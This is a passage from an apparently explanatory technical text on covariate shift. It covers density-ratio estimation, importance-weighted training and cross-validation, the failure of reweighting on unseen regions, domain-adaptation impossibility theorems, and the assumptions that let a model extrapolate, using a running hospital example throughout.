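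Direct density-ratio fitting instead chooses a flexible function $\hat w(x)$ and adjusts it until it approximates the true ratio. The method known as KLIEP, from Sugiyama and colleagues, makes the reweighted training distribution $\hat w(x)\,p_{tr}(x)$ as close as possible to $p_{te}(x)$ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. Only one term of that divergence depends on $\hat w$, so the method amounts to maximising the average of $\log \hat w(x)$ over the deployment sample while keeping the average of $\hat w(x)$ over the training sample at 1. Least-squares importance fitting minimises the squared error between $\hat w$ and $w$. The true ratio is unknown, but since $w(x)\,p_{tr}(x) = p_{te}(x)$, expanding the square gives

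$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{tr}}\left[(\hat w - w)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}_{p_{tr}}\left[\hat w^2\right] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{te}}\left[\hat w\right] + \text{constant}$$

Both remaining averages are easy to estimate from the two samples.

If age band is the only feature and the samples have exactly the stated proportions, all of these methods can recover the weights 1/3 and 2. Their results differ when the inputs are complex, because the estimates then depend on the chosen classifier, kernel or function. All have difficulty when the distributions are far apart. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* describes one remedy, which is to build a chain of intermediate datasets, estimate the ratio between each neighbouring pair and multiply the results.

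### Choosing between models

Developers often compare models by *cross-validation*. They train each model on part of the data, measure its error on the rest, and repeat this with different parts held out. The result estimates the error under the training distribution, which can lead them to choose the wrong model for hospital A. Suppose a second model is wrong for 10% of patients in both age bands:

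| Model | Error under 40 | Error at 40 to 64 | Error in training mix | Error at hospital A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 15% | 9% | 13% |
| Alternative | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Ordinary cross-validation favours the original model, although the alternative is better at hospital A. *Importance-weighted cross-validation* multiplies each held-out loss by the patient's weight. If the weights are correct, the weighting identity implies that the average of these weighted losses is an unbiased estimate of the deployment error of a model trained on slightly fewer examples. In practice, however, the estimate can be too low. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, Kouw and Loog found in 2016 that several importance-weighted estimates were consistently below the true expected error.

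### Why large weights hurt

The true weights average 1 over the training distribution, so the effective sample size is roughly $n/\mathbb{E}_{p_{tr}}[w^2]$. The denominator, called the *second moment* of the weights, is about 1.67 for hospital A. It can be far larger when deployment cases come mainly from a region with few training cases.

In the earlier example, only three of the 10,000 patients were over 64, so each of those three would need a weight of 1,000 to match hospital B. The effective sample size would be about 33, and a mistake on one of the three would raise the estimated error by 10 percentage points.

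In *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) proved guarantees for weighted learning that allow individual weights to be arbitrarily large, provided the weights' second moment is bounded. The logarithm of this second moment is the Rényi divergence of order 2, one of a family of measures of the difference between distributions.

The condition can fail even when the two distributions have the same support. Suppose a single feature follows a normal distribution with mean zero in both training and deployment. If its variance in deployment is at least twice its variance in training, the weights' second moment is infinite, because the squared deployment density falls no faster in the tails than the training density. The effective sample size computed from any finite sample is still finite, and it may look reassuring until the sample includes a rare case with a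 huge weight.

Kernel mean matching has a similar limit. Even when the weights are exactly right, the reweighted training average can differ from the deployment average. Huang and colleagues bound the distance between them by a multiple of $\sqrt{B^2/m + 1/m'}$, where $B$ is the largest weight and $m$ and $m'$ are the numbers of training and deployment cases. If the largest weight is ten times as big, the developers need a hundred times as many training cases to keep the first term the same.

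An irrelevant feature can also make the weights extreme. Chen, Goel and colleagues (2022) showed this in *MANDOLINE* with synthetic data in which one relevant attribute shifted between training and deployment. They added a feature unrelated to the model's performance. It equalled 1 for every deployment example but for only a small fraction $p$ of the training examples, so only that fraction resembled the deployment data. With 1,000 training examples and $p$ = 1%, about ten examples would determine the whole estimate.

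They then used a classifier to estimate weights from all the features. For small $p$, the weighted estimate was further from the deployment performance than the unweighted one. Weighting on the relevant attribute alone gave a relative error of 0.01.

With the Mandoline method, the user names the groups whose proportions have probably changed, and the weights are calculated from those groups. In one test, only 1% of the labelled face photographs were blurry, compared with 30% in deployment. For one type of network, accuracy was about 97.4% on the labelled photographs and 95.6% in deployment. Weighting by blurriness estimated the deployment accuracy to within 0.16 percentage points on average. Weights from a classifier based on image features gave estimates that were off by 0.53 points. Kernel mean matching was off by 1.76 points, no better than using no weights.

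Feature-based weighting was sometimes more accurate. On a task of detecting toxic comments, classifier weights had an average error of 0.03 points, against 0.12 for Mandoline. Mandoline did better with eight models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, when the deployment sentences came from many more genres. On a two-class version of that task, the unweighted estimate was off by 3.0 points on average, the three feature-based methods by 3.3 to 3.7, and Mandoline by 1.6. Mandoline's groups were based on the models' own predictions and uncertainty. Grouping introduces its own bias if the groups miss a change that affects performance.

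### Flattened and clipped weights

Developers can also accept some bias in exchange for a larger effective sample size. A common way to do this is to raise each weight to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. A power of 0 gives ordinary training, and a power of 1 gives the full correction. For hospital A:

| Power $\lambda$ | Weight under 40 | Weight at 40 to 64 | Share of total weight at 40 to 64 | Effective sample size |
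|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 40% | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 1.41 | 62% | 832 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 2 | 80% | 600 |

With $\lambda$ = 0.5, training targets a population between the study's and the hospital's. Shimodaira later wrote, in the closing chapter of the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, that his 2000 paper was less about weighting itself than about a criterion for improving a fit by adjusting the weights. Weighted cross-validation can also choose $\lambda$. It should use the full weights on the held-out cases, because the goal is still to reduce error at hospital A.

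A related method, *relative weighting*, replaces the ratio with $p_{te}(x)/\left((1-\lambda)\,p_{tr}(x) + \lambda\,p_{te}(x)\right)$, which never exceeds $1/\lambda$. Developers can also *clip* the weights, capping each at a set limit.

Shannon, Liu and Reluga (2026), in *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation*, combine several of these techniques to fill in missing entries in a dataset. They train a model on rows where an entry is present and use it to predict the entry in rows where it is missing, which is a covariate shift if the gaps depend only on recorded variables. They estimate the weights by logistic regression, clip them at the 5th and 95th percentiles, and choose the power by cross-validation. In simulations, this consistently reduced the root-mean-square error compared with the same methods without weights, but only by an average of 3%.

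### Does a flexible model need weights?

So far, the weights have mostly served to measure error. Whether they also improve training depends on how well the model can represent the true relation. Suppose that 2% of patients under 40 and 10% of those aged 40 to 64 fall ill. A model that gives everyone the same risk learns 5.2% from the unweighted study and 8.4%, the hospital's actual average, with hospital A's weights. A model with a separate risk for each age band learns 2% and 10% either way, because all patients in a band have the same weight.

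The single-risk model is *misspecified*, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the true relation. Shimodaira showed that with enough data, an unweighted misspecified model approaches the best approximation for the training distribution, while a weighted one approaches the best approximation for deployment. If the model is correctly specified, both approach the true relation, and the unweighted fit is better because its estimates vary less.

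In his chapter of the same book, Storkey therefore considers the benefit of weighting to be computational, with no fundamental implications for modelling. Weighting helps a simple model fit the region that matters, but a sufficiently flexible model can fit every region without it. His example is a Gaussian process, a regression method that places a probability distribution over possible functions. Giving less weight to one of its data points would only make its predictions less certain.

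Gretton, who helped develop kernel mean matching, came to a similar view from experiments. He found that with plenty of data and careful cross-validation, weighting made a fairly small difference and didn't always help. In the earlier paper by Huang and colleagues, he and his coauthors had reported that weighting beat unweighted training on every benchmark. They used kernels there that they described as somewhat large. Large kernels make a model smoother and less flexible, which may partly explain why the results differed.

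Gretton still saw good reasons to weight a simple model. It is easier to interpret, and safer when there are many features and few examples, as in brain-imaging studies. Shimodaira made a related point about evolutionary trees. Biologists keep making their models of DNA evolution more elaborate, but the data grow faster, so the models remain clearly misspecified.

Sugiyama objected that developers don't know in advance which model is flexible enough. One that is too flexible has high variance, so they have to compare candidates, some of which will be misspecified. Under covariate shift, ordinary cross-validation gives biased scores for the misspecified ones, so he called the weights indispensable. His argument is compatible with Storkey's, because developers may need weights to choose a model even if they can then train it without them.

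Several later studies found that very flexible models can learn well without weights, but most assumed that the model could represent the true relation. Even a flexible model may be unable to do this, for example if all its functions are smooth and the true relation has a sudden jump. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, dropped the assumption for kernel ridge regression, which can be a simple linear model or a very flexible one depending on the kernel. They proved that when the model can't represent the true relation, the function that the fitted model approaches depends on the weights, and the importance weights lead to the best approximation for deployment. If the model can represent the true relation, it approaches that relation with or without the weights.

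Their result extends Shimodaira's conclusion to flexible models, but it doesn't mean that weights help with every sample. They also show that clipping the weights at a suitable limit can make the model converge faster than using the exact ones. For a given dataset, weighting helps if it removes more error from a poor fit than it adds through higher variance. Weighted cross-validation can test this.

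### Deep networks

Deep neural networks are often flexible enough to classify every training example correctly. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested how these networks respond to class weights in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a significant effect early in training, but after enough passes through the data, the results for most ratios were indistinguishable from those of unweighted training. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. These experiments weighted whole classes, so they don't directly test the correction of covariate shift.

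The explanation lies in the loss function. Let $z$ be an example's *margin*, which measures how far the network's score is on the correct side of the boundary. For large $z$, the usual logistic loss is close to $e^{-z}$, so a weight $w$ gives

$$w\,e^{-z} = e^{-(z-\ln w)}$$

A weight of 256 is therefore equivalent to lowering the margin by $\ln 256 \approx 5.5$. Once the network classifies every example correctly, it can keep reducing the loss by increasing all the margins, so a fixed difference of 5.5 matters less and less. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) formalised this behaviour in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. This behaviour also helps explain the effect of L2 regularisation, which stops the margins from growing indefinitely.

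*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang et al., 2021) responded by using losses that fall like a power of the margin $z$, as $z^{-\alpha}$. Since $w\,z^{-\alpha} = (z/w^{1/\alpha})^{-\alpha}$, a weight $w$ divides the margin by a constant factor, which matters just as much when the margins are large. The paper found that weights have more effect with such losses, even when a model has enough parameters to fit every training example. The fading effect that Byrd and Lipton observed is therefore not inevitable in large networks.

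It also depends on whether the network can separate the training examples. In the hospital example, two patients with identical recorded features can have different outcomes, so no network can classify both correctly and the weights can still affect the fit. Even when the weights don't affect training, they remain useful for evaluation, because the 13% estimate doesn't depend on how the developers trained the model.

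Researchers have since looked for conditions under which weighting works in deep networks. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) explains the early effect using a simplified network whose final-layer features can take any values. *Adaptive deep nonparametric regression from dependent data under covariate shift* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a weighted and regularised network satisfies the same error bound as one trained without shift. The bound is an upper limit on the weighted network's error, so it doesn't show that an unweighted network would do worse.

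*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) proposes calculating the weights from a network's learned representation instead of the original inputs. Like Mandoline's groups, a good representation can leave out irrelevant features that would make the weights extreme. But if it also leaves out something that affects the outcome, patients with the same representation can have different risks in training and deployment, and the weights will no longer correct the shift.

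## Why reweighting cannot reach an unseen region

At hospital B, the developers can weight the study's patients to match the hospital's patients under 65, as they did at hospital A. But 30% of hospital B's patients are 65 or over, and the study included no one that old. A weight only multiplies the loss on an example that exists, so the weighted average leaves out the error on these older patients.

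### What the weighted average leaves out

As before, $L(x)$ is the model's average loss on cases with features $x$, and $S_{tr}$ and $S_{te}$ are the training and deployment supports. Write $U$ for the unseen region, the part of $S_{te}$ outside $S_{tr}$. Every deployment case falls either inside $S_{tr}$ or in $U$, so the expected error is a sum of two parts:

$$R(f) = \underbrace{\int_{S_{tr}} p_{te}(x)\,L(x)\,dx}_{\text{covered part}} + \underbrace{\int_{U} p_{te}(x)\,L(x)\,dx}_{\text{unseen part}}$$

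The weighted objective, $J(f)$, is an average over the training distribution, which gives $U$ no probability. The training density cancels as it did in the weighting identity, but only inside $S_{tr}$:

$$J(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{tr}}\left[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\right] = \int_{S_{tr}} p_{te}(x)\,L(x)\,dx$$

This is exactly the covered part. If $u$ is the share of deployment cases that fall in $U$, and $R_U(f)$ is the model's average loss on them, then

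$$R(f) - J(f) = u\,R_U(f)$$

When $u > 0$ and the loss is always positive, the right-hand side is positive, so $J(f) < R(f)$ for every model. Fang and colleagues prove this inequality for both support relations that produce an unseen region. The logistic loss is positive for any finite model score, so the inequality applies to it. The 0-or-1 loss can equal zero, so for error rates $J(f) \le R(f)$, with equality only if the model makes no mistakes in the unseen region.

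The importance weight is undefined in $U$, but $J(f)$ never uses it there, so a program that computes the weighted average will run normally and return a number.

### Hospital B's error rate

The developers test their model on the same 1,000 new patients from the training source, this time with hospital B's weights:

| Age band | Patients | Mistakes | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted mistakes |
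|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 600 | 30 | 1/3 | 200 | 10 |
| 40 to 64 | 400 | 60 | 1.25 | 500 | 75 |
| 65 and over | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 90 | | 700 | 85 |

The weighted error is 85/1,000 = 8.5%, lower than the 9% measured in training. The model appears to do better at the hospital only because the calculation treats it as making no mistakes on 30% of the patients there.

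The true error is 8.5% plus 0.30 times the model's error on patients aged 65 and over. If the model is wrong for 15% of them, as it is for those aged 40 to 64, the true error is 13%. If it does no better than a coin toss, the true error is 23.5%. The study doesn't rule out any error rate for these older patients, so the true error can lie anywhere from 8.5% to 38.5%. This range is 30 percentage points wide because older patients make up 30% of the hospital's patients, and testing more patients from the training source would not narrow it. With a loss that has no maximum, such as squared error, the range would have no upper limit.

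Many analysts divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. When the training data cover every deployment case, the true weights average 1 and the two calculations nearly agree. At hospital B, the weights average 0.7, and the normalised estimate is 85/700 = 12.1%. This is the correct error rate for the hospital's patients under 65, but using it for the whole hospital assumes that the model has the same error rate on older patients.

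Normalising also removes the one visible sign of trouble, the average weight of 0.7. Some methods for estimating weights normalise automatically. KLIEP, for example, fixes the average at 1, so with one weight for each age band it would give 0.48 and 1.79 instead of 0.33 and 1.25. The effective sample size doesn't reveal the problem either. It is about 708 for hospital B and 600 for hospital A, so hospital B looks safer even though it has the unseen region.

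### What the model learns there

Training on the weighted objective has the same limitation. Two models that agree on every patient under 65 have the same $J(f)$, even if their predictions for a 70-year-old differ. Those predictions depend on the model's form and how the developers fit it, not on any evidence about older patients.

Fang and colleagues illustrate this with two small tasks. In both, points are spread evenly over a two-by-two grid of squares, each entirely red or entirely blue. The training data cover only the left squares, with red above and blue below, but deployment covers all four. In one task the right squares repeat the pattern on the left, and in the other they reverse it, making a checkerboard.

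The training density is 1/2 in each left-hand square and the deployment density is 1/4, so every training point gets a weight of 1/2. Equal weights don't change which model fits best, so reweighting is equivalent to ordinary training and produces the same result in both tasks. The simplest boundary is a horizontal line that continues to the right. It classifies every point correctly in the first task. In the checkerboard, it misclassifies every point on the right, so its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

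They ran the experiment with 200 training points and four labelled deployment points, one from each square. A reweighting method for deep networks did very well on the first task. On the checkerboard, it did worse than a model trained only on the four deployment points. The method had the same four points but used them only to weight the training points, which were all on the left. Reweighting those gives the model no information about the right, so labels from the right help only if the model trains on them. Fang and colleagues note a similar problem with methods that learn weights directly from labelled deployment data.

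### The argument for new labels

The usual conclusion is that the developers must collect outcomes from patients aged 65 and over. The argument for it has three premises:

1. The relation between features and outcomes, $p(y|x)$, is the same in training and deployment.
2. No training label comes from the unseen region.
3. Nothing that the developers know or assume links outcomes in the unseen region to outcomes elsewhere.

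Suppose for simplicity that the features fully determine whether a patient falls ill, so that a *labelling rule* gives one outcome for each possible patient. If we take any rule that fits the study and reverse its outcomes for everyone aged 65 and over, the new rule fits just as well, because the study contains none of these patients. Since nothing links the older patients to the younger ones, the developers have no reason to prefer either rule.

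A learning algorithm cannot distinguish the two rules either. Its inputs are the study's labelled patients and perhaps some unlabelled records from hospital B, which are identical under both rules, so it produces the same model (or the same distribution over models, if it is randomized). That model's prediction for a 70-year-old is wrong under one of the two rules. Only outcomes from patients in the unseen region can show which rule is correct, so reliable predictions for the hospital's older patients require collecting such outcomes.

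The premise about links has to allow links between patients within the unseen region while denying any that cross its boundary. If it denied all links between patients, a hundred outcomes from 70-year-olds would reveal only what happened to those hundred people, and new labels would be nearly useless. Collecting labels makes sense because we expect similar patients to have similar risks. Somebody who accepts that 70-year-olds resemble 71-year-olds but denies that 64-year-olds tell us anything about 65-year-olds needs a reason for drawing the line there. A recruitment rule isn't a good reason, because it doesn't determine how illness develops.

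### Is covariate shift an empty assumption?

In the closing chapter of the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, the learning theorist Shai Ben-David objected more broadly that the covariate-shift assumption is "practically vacuous" unless researchers also restrict the set of possible labelling rules. Realistic problems have far more possible inputs than examples, so the same input is unlikely to appear in both the training and deployment samples. If no input appears in both, any labels on the two samples are consistent with one fixed rule.

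In his example, every training case has the label 1 and every deployment case has the label 0. This can fully satisfy covariate shift, because the same rule can label all the cases while the training distribution contains only inputs labeled 1 and the deployment distribution contains only inputs labeled 0. Nothing a model learns from the training cases would help it in deployment.

His objection also applies to hospital A if its records are so detailed that no two patients match exactly. Even where the training data cover every kind of patient, the developers must assume something about how similar patients compare. As the study grows, it includes patients ever closer to each of hospital A's, so the assumption has to cover smaller and smaller differences. For a 70-year-old at hospital B, the nearest study patient will always be at least five years younger, however large the study gets.

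Ben-David added that the assumption does gain content when combined with a restriction on the labelling rules, such as that a linear function approximates the labels well. In the same chapter, Storkey argued that knowledge of the training data would be of no use in the new setting without some understanding of the possible shifts. He expected only "the most foolhardy practitioner" to rely on a correction without ever checking its results on deployment cases, so practitioners would eventually need some information from deployment.

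### The impossibility theorems

Ben-David and his collaborators turned this kind of objection into theorems. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied algorithms that receive labelled training cases and unlabelled deployment cases. They asked whether covariate shift, combined with one of two further conditions, guarantees success:

- **A small joint error.** Some single model in the chosen class has a low error in both training and deployment.
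- **A small distance between the inputs.** Any two models in the class disagree about as often on training inputs as on deployment inputs.

Neither combination is enough, as *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) states formally. For each one, there are training and deployment distributions for which every algorithm fails on some labelling rule, meaning that its error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. This holds whatever the sizes of the two samples.

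A simplified example shows why a small joint error isn't enough. Suppose everyone in the study is under 65 and nobody falls ill, and the developers want to use their model on a geriatric ward that admits nobody under 65. They consider only rules that predict illness from some cutoff age upwards. If everyone on the ward will fall ill, a cutoff of 65 is right for every patient in both groups. If nobody on the ward will fall ill, a cutoff above every patient's age is right for all of them. The joint error is zero in either case, but the developers can't tell from the study which cutoff is right for the ward.

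This example also shows a limit of Ben-David's remedy. The developers restricted the labelling rules to a very small class, but this didn't help because the study left the cutoff undetermined. A restriction is useful only if it and the training data together determine what happens in the unseen region.

A small distance between the inputs can be misleading in another way. Suppose the input is a patient's exact date of birth, the study admits only people born on odd-numbered days, and the hospital treats only people born on even-numbered days. Two rules with different cutoff dates disagree about people born between the cutoffs, and that interval contains nearly equal shares of the study's patients and the hospital's. A distance that compares these shares is therefore small. Yet covariate shift alone still allows an absurd rule in which even-day patients have exactly the opposite outcomes to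 odd-day patients of the same age.

Both values of 1/2 in the theorems follow from a short calculation. If two labelling rules agree on every training input and disagree on every deployment input, then any model's deployment errors under the two rules add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. This holds for every sample the algorithm might receive. The probabilities of an error of at least 1/2 under each rule therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of these probabilities is 1/2 or more.

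Ben-David and colleagues found pairs of tasks that look identical in the training data, yet reweighting greatly improves the result on one and badly damages the result on the other.

If the joint error and the distance are both small, even the simplest algorithm succeeds and the covariate-shift assumption is redundant, as Redko and colleagues explain. The assumption cannot replace either condition. This result is of little help to hospital B, because checking the joint error requires outcomes from the hospital's older patients.

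### Hard problems without an unseen region

A later result is even more pessimistic. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) proves that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. These assumptions allow a case in which no importance weight exceeds 2, so there is no unseen region. A 2018 paper disputes how much this result shows.

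The proof is by reduction from a problem known as Left/Right. Half of the possible inputs have the label 0 and half have the label 1, with no pattern to distinguish them. The training data come from both halves, but the deployment inputs come from only one, and the algorithm must work out which. An unlabelled deployment input helps only if it also appears in the training sample. As in the birthday problem, such matches become likely once the sample sizes reach roughly the square root of the number of possible inputs.

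Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018), in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, give the exact bound. Let $N$ be the number of possible inputs, $\epsilon$ the largest acceptable error and $\delta$ the acceptable chance of exceeding it. No algorithm can succeed on every such problem if the labelled and unlabelled samples together contain fewer than

$$\sqrt{(1-2(\epsilon+\delta))\,N} - 2$$

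cases. With $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, twenty yes-or-no features require over 900 cases, and forty require over 900,000. Most of these can be unlabelled deployment cases, which Ben-David and Urner point out are often much cheaper to obtain than labels.

Pagnoni and colleagues reply that the bound concerns only problems that are hard even without a shift. If the deployment inputs came from both halves, there would be no shift, but an algorithm would still know the labels only of inputs it had already seen. They conclude that the interesting question is what difficulty a shift adds to a problem that is otherwise learnable.

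Their comparison changes the problem more than they acknowledge. In the original version, every deployment case has the same label, so one labelled deployment case would reveal the labels of all the others. The problem is hard for the algorithm because it has no deployment labels. In their version without a shift, the algorithm would need labels for a large share of all possible inputs.

However, they prove that if no importance weight exceeds $w$, the error in deployment is at most $w$ times the error in training. At hospital A the largest weight is 2, so a training error of 9% guarantees an error of at most 18% at the hospital (the actual figure is 13%). An algorithm that can learn the labelling rule efficiently without a shift can therefore also do so with one, by aiming for a training error $w$ times smaller. The number of examples needed grows as a power of $w$, and they warn that it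 could easily be orders of magnitude larger than without a shift.

This guarantee depends on full coverage. With the weight of 1,000 from the earlier example of three older patients, guaranteeing an error of 10% at hospital B would require a training error of 0.01%. With no older patients, no finite $w$ exists and the guarantee no longer holds. Pagnoni and colleagues accept that learning can be impossible when the two supports don't overlap. Their paper replies to the 2012 paper, so it does not affect the 2010 theorems.

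### Error bounds with a gap in them

Theorists have tried to bound the deployment error with a sum of quantities that developers can measure. Redko and colleagues found that such bounds typically combine the training error, the distance between the training and deployment input distributions, and a term for the difficulty of the problem. Estimating this last term usually requires some labelled deployment data.

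Other bounds include a measure of concept shift, which has no definite value outside the training support. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* shows how this affects a 2019 bound by Zhao and colleagues that compares the labelling rules in training and deployment. The bound averages the disagreement between the two rules over the training inputs and over the deployment inputs, then uses the smaller average. At hospital B, the average over deployment inputs could be anything from 0 to 0.30, even if age affects illness the same way everywhere. The average over the study's patients is well defined, but it is zero whatever happens to the patients over 64.

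A bound published by Germain and colleagues in 2016, one of those that Redko and colleagues survey, puts the unseen region in a term of its own. It belongs to the PAC-Bayes family, which covers predictions from a random draw among many models. For a single model, and with the largest weight $w_{\max}$ as the measure of the shift, it reduces to

$$R(f) \le w_{\max}\,R_{tr}(f) + u\,\sup_{h} R_U(h)$$

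where $R_{tr}(f)$ is the training error and the last factor is the worst error that any model in the class makes in the unseen region. At hospital B, the covered part contributes at most 1.25 × 9% = 11.25%. If the class includes a model that is wrong about every older patient, the other term adds the full 30%, giving a limit of about 41%. The exact limit calculated earlier was 38.5%. More training data can improve the estimate of the first term, but they don't affect the second.

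### The premise that can be denied

Of the three premises, the developers can usefully reject only the third, that nothing links the unseen region to the rest. If they have good reason to believe, for instance, that the risk of illness never falls with age, they can conclude that the rate at 70 is at least as high as the rate among 64-year-olds. Rejecting the premise that $p(y|x)$ is unchanged would make things worse, because they could no longer trust the study for the younger patients either. They cannot reject the premise that the study has no labels from the unseen region, because the recruitment rule guarantees it.

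## Assumptions that let a model predict beyond its training data

If the developers at hospital B knew only that the risk of illness never falls with age, they couldn't rule out a rate of 100% at age 70, so a useful prediction needs a stronger assumption. Every trained model has one built in, because it returns a number for a 70-year-old even if its developers never considered such patients.

### A formula for the whole range

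One strong assumption is that a *functional form*, a formula with a few constants, holds both inside and outside the training data. The training data are then needed only to estimate the constants.

Suppose the true relation is $y = x^2$, without noise, and the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A developer who assumes a straight line estimates its constants by least squares:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\text{Cov}(x, x^2)}{\text{Var}(x)} = \frac{1/12}{1/12} = 1, \qquad \text{intercept} = \frac{1}{3} - \frac{1}{2} = -\frac{1}{6}$$

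The fitted line is $x - 1/6$. Its root-mean-square error between 0 and 1 is $\sqrt{1/180}$, or about 0.075. At $x = 2$ it predicts 1.83, where the true value is 4, an error 29 times as large.

| Model | Typical error between 0 and 1 | Prediction at $x = 2$ (truth: 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.075 | 1.83 |
| Decision tree with many leaves | Close to 0 | About 1 |
| Neural network with ReLU units | Close to 0 | About 3 |
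| Quadratic formula | 0 | 4 |

The tree fits the training range far better than the line, but its prediction at $x = 2$ is further from the truth. Good accuracy on held-out cases from the training range therefore doesn't show that a model will extrapolate well.

With enough examples, the developer would notice that the line is wrong, because its errors follow a curve. But no number of examples between 0 and 1 can distinguish $y = x^2$ from a relation that follows $x^2$ up to 1 and then stays flat. The developer needs some other reason to trust the formula beyond 1, such as physics.

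### How common models continue

A decision tree divides the inputs into cells and predicts the average training outcome in each. Any input above the last split falls into the outermost cell, so the prediction stays at about 1 however large $x$ becomes. Averaging or adding many trees doesn't change this, because each tree's prediction is constant beyond its last split.

Many neural networks use *ReLU* units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit adds a kink to an otherwise straight function. A network has finitely many units, so its function has finitely many straight pieces and is exactly linear beyond the last kink in any direction. A network that closely fits $x^2$ near $x = 1$ has a slope of about 2 there. If it has no kinks beyond that point, it roughly follows the line $2x - 1$ and predicts about 3 at $x = 2$.

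In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that ReLU networks trained by gradient descent quickly become linear as inputs move away from the origin in any direction, so they extrapolate most nonlinear relations badly. They can learn a linear relation correctly if the training data are diverse enough. The paper also argues that networks extrapolate better when developers build the right nonlinearity into the architecture or the features. If the relation is quadratic, for example, a developer could supply $x^2$ as a feature so that the network only has to learn a linear relation.

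Far from its training data, a Gaussian process with one of the most common kernels returns to predicting the average the developer assumed beforehand, as Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026) explain in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*. Its uncertainty estimate also rises, so a user gets some warning.

### A limit on the slope

Developers who don't trust any formula may still accept that the outcome cannot change too fast. If the slope never exceeds $L$ in either direction, then a known value at $x_0$ limits the value at $x$:

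$$|f(x) - f(x_0)| \le L\,|x - x_0|$$

With $L = 4$ and the known value $f(1) = 1$, the outcome at $x = 1.1$ must lie between 0.6 and 1.4. At $x = 2$ it can lie anywhere from −3 to 5. Both ranges contain the true outcome, but the width of the range grows in proportion to the distance from the data.

The developers also can't take $L$ from the training data. The steepest slope of $x^2$ between 0 and 1 is 2, and using that as $L$ would give a range of −1 to 3 at $x = 2$, which misses the true value of 4.

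Such a limit can still be useful close to the boundary. Suppose 10% of 64-year-olds fall ill and the rate changes by at most one percentage point per year of age. The rate at 70 is then between 4% and 16%, or between 10% and 16% if it also never falls with age. Under both assumptions, the rate at 85 could be anywhere from 10% to 31%.

Error bounds that add a penalty for the distance between the training and deployment distributions often depend on this assumption (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026, *Into the Danger Zone*). If the training inputs fill a $d$-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the deployment inputs fill one with sides of length $1+\delta$, the penalty grows in proportion to $\delta\sqrt{d}$. More training data can reduce the training error to zero without affecting the penalty, so these bounds are useful only for small shifts.

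### Very smooth relations

An *analytic* function equals a power series around every point. Polynomials, exponentials and sine waves are all analytic. Two analytic functions that agree on an interval must agree on the whole line, so an analytic function's exact values between 0 and 1 would determine its value at 2, even if the developer specified no formula.

Real measurements contain noise, and extrapolation amplifies it. Suppose the developer has 1,000 examples of $y = x^2$ with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and fits either a quadratic or a polynomial of degree five. Both can represent the true relation. Standard regression theory gives the following approximate errors:

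| Polynomial | Typical error between 0 and 1 | Typical error at $x = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Degree 2 | 0.005 | 0.09 |
| Degree 5 | 0.008 | 18 |

The two fits are nearly indistinguishable inside the training range, but the degree-five prediction at $x = 2$ is useless. Write $\omega$ for the distance of the new input from the centre of the training range, measured in half-widths of that range. Each extra degree multiplies the error by a factor that approaches

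$$\zeta(\omega) = \omega + \sqrt{\omega^2 - 1}$$

At $x = 2$, $\omega$ is 3 and the factor is about 5.8.

Adcock and colleagues worked out how far a model can extrapolate before this instability becomes a problem. Their theory covers functions of very many variables, with training inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1 in each. Deployment inputs can follow any distribution inside a larger box, even if they all fall outside the training range. They prove that the error with $m$ training examples falls roughly as $m^{1-1/p}$, ignoring logarithmic factors and a separate noise term. Here $p$ lies between 0 and 1, and the error falls faster when $p$ is smaller.

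The function has to be smooth enough for this. If the box extends to the same $\omega$ in every variable, one condition is

$$\left(\zeta(\omega)^{2/p-1} - 1\right)\sum_i b_i < \varepsilon$$

Here $b_i$ is small if the function is very smooth in variable $i$, and $\varepsilon$ is the overall allowance for extending the function beyond the training range. The $b_i$ must also shrink quickly enough from one variable to the next. For an error that falls like $1/m$, $p$ is 1/2, and the allowance must exceed the sum of the $b_i$ by a factor of 2.8 at $\omega = 1.1$, 17 at $\omega = 1.5$ and 51 at $\omega = 2$.

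Unlike bounds based on a limited slope, this guarantee keeps improving as the training data grow. Extrapolation slows the improvement less when there are many variables. In low dimensions, polynomial fits to such functions improve exponentially fast inside the training range, but stable extrapolation loses most of that speed. With infinitely many variables, the usual rate inside the range is only a power of $m$, and extrapolation within a permitted box of this kind keeps the same power.

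The theorems for neural networks cover specially constructed families, so they don't automatically apply to every network a developer trains. The assumption is most credible for the solutions of physical equations, which mathematicians have often proved to be analytic. It is much less credible in medicine. If a country offers a free vaccine from age 65, the risk of illness can jump at that age, and data on younger patients would not show the jump.

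### Noise that shifts the input

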